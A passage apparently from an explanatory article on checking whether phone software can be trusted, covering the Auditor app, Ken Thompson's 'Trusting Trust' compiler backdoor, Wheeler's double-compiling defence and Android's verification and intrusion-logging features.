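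The record of what software started can also be out of date. Suppose Bob's phone starts normally at eight, and at noon an intruder uses a flaw in a messaging app to take control of the running system. If the intruder changes only the phone's memory, the hashed files are still intact, and an attestation at one o'clock may look the same as one at eight. Auditor adds some checks in ordinary software, but an intruder with enough control could falsify those.

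Restarting the phone often removes an intrusion that exists only in memory, but the intruder may be able to use the same flaw again. The version number in the attestation helps here because it shows whether Bob has the latest fixes.

Auditor also checks only one device. If Alice's phone changes her account number, or Bob's earphones change what he hears, Bob's phone will still pass the check. A microphone that signed its own recordings would cover an earlier part of the path, but it would also need trustworthy software.

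### Why reading the source code is not enough

Experts can often find a hidden function by reading a program's *source code*, the text that programmers write. But a phone's processor runs instructions that another program, called a *compiler*, produces from this text, and a malicious compiler can add instructions that aren't in the source code.

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described how to hide a backdoor in a program without leaving a trace in that program's source code. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program. The login program's source code remained clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have found the trick.

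He therefore also changed the compiler so that it inserted both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the source code. The compiler's clean source code still produced a compiler that added the password to the clean login program. The same method could target the program that handles Alice's voice during a call.

According to thaliaarchi in *Trusting Trust*, Thompson has confirmed that he built the compiler with the hidden code. A mistake in that code made the compiler grow by one byte every time it translated itself. Someone in another department noticed the growth, and might never have examined the compiler otherwise. They rebuilt it from lower-level code, which happened to remove the hidden code.

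Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that people can't trust code they did not create entirely themselves. He added that malicious code becomes harder to find at lower levels, down to the instructions inside a processor. Nobody can build a whole phone alone, so users seem to have no choice but to trust the people who made it.

### Compiling with a second compiler

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a reply to Thompson in his doctoral dissertation. His method tests a suspect compiler with the help of an independent one, and all three steps translate the same text, the suspect compiler's source code:

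| Step | Compiler that does the translating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The suspect compiler | Version A |
| 2 | The independent compiler | Version B, which should behave like A but contains different instructions |
| 3 | Version B | Version C, which should match A exactly |

A and B contain different instructions because two compilers translate the same source code differently. But if both are faithful to the source code, they do the same job, so B should produce a file, C, that is identical to A. If the suspect compiler secretly copies a trick into its successor, A will differ from C because only A will contain the trick.

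The method fails if the independent compiler contains the same trick. It can give false alarms, for example if a compiler writes the current time into every file. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to read that code, and the processor could still misbehave.

Thompson was right that reading source code doesn't settle what a machine does, but Wheeler's method makes Thompson's conclusion too pessimistic. Users now only have to trust that two compilers from separate makers don't share a hidden trick, which is much easier than trusting one compiler completely.

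Bob can't do this for most of the software on his phone, because he would need its source code. Apple is unusually open about its AI servers, but even for those it publishes the finished programs and only part of the source code.

### What owners of ordinary phones can check

Android phones check their operating system every time they start. Google's *Understand warning about operating system safety* explains that the owner may see a warning if the code has changed or comes from an untrusted source. Anyone who buys a used phone can restart it and watch for this warning before entering a password.

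Some criminals distribute altered versions of Android that look official. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announced a check to expose these versions that resembles Auditor but is easier to use. It is part of Android 17 and will come to Pixel phones first. Android Authority tried an unfinished version in June, as described in *Here's your most detailed look yet at how Android 17 OS verification* (2026). The owner opens a Google web page on a second device, scans the page's QR code with the phone being checked, and reads the result on the second device.

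The page labelled the reviewer's test version of Android "not widely used". A version made for a single person would presumably get the same label, which could alert even an owner who has never heard of public logs. Google had not launched the check by late June, and it isn't included in the company's December list of new security features, *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*.

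People who have reason to fear a targeted attack can turn on intrusion logging, which Google developed with Amnesty International, Reporters Without Borders and others. It keeps records that an investigator can examine if the owner later suspects an intrusion, including one that happened after the phone started. Since December 2026 it has been an expert feature within Android's Advanced Protection mode. The owner must turn it on separately, and must do so before an intrusion to have a record of it.

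Owners of other phones have fewer options. Auditor doesn't support any Samsung models. iPhones verify their own software at start-up, but owners can't use Auditor to check the result.
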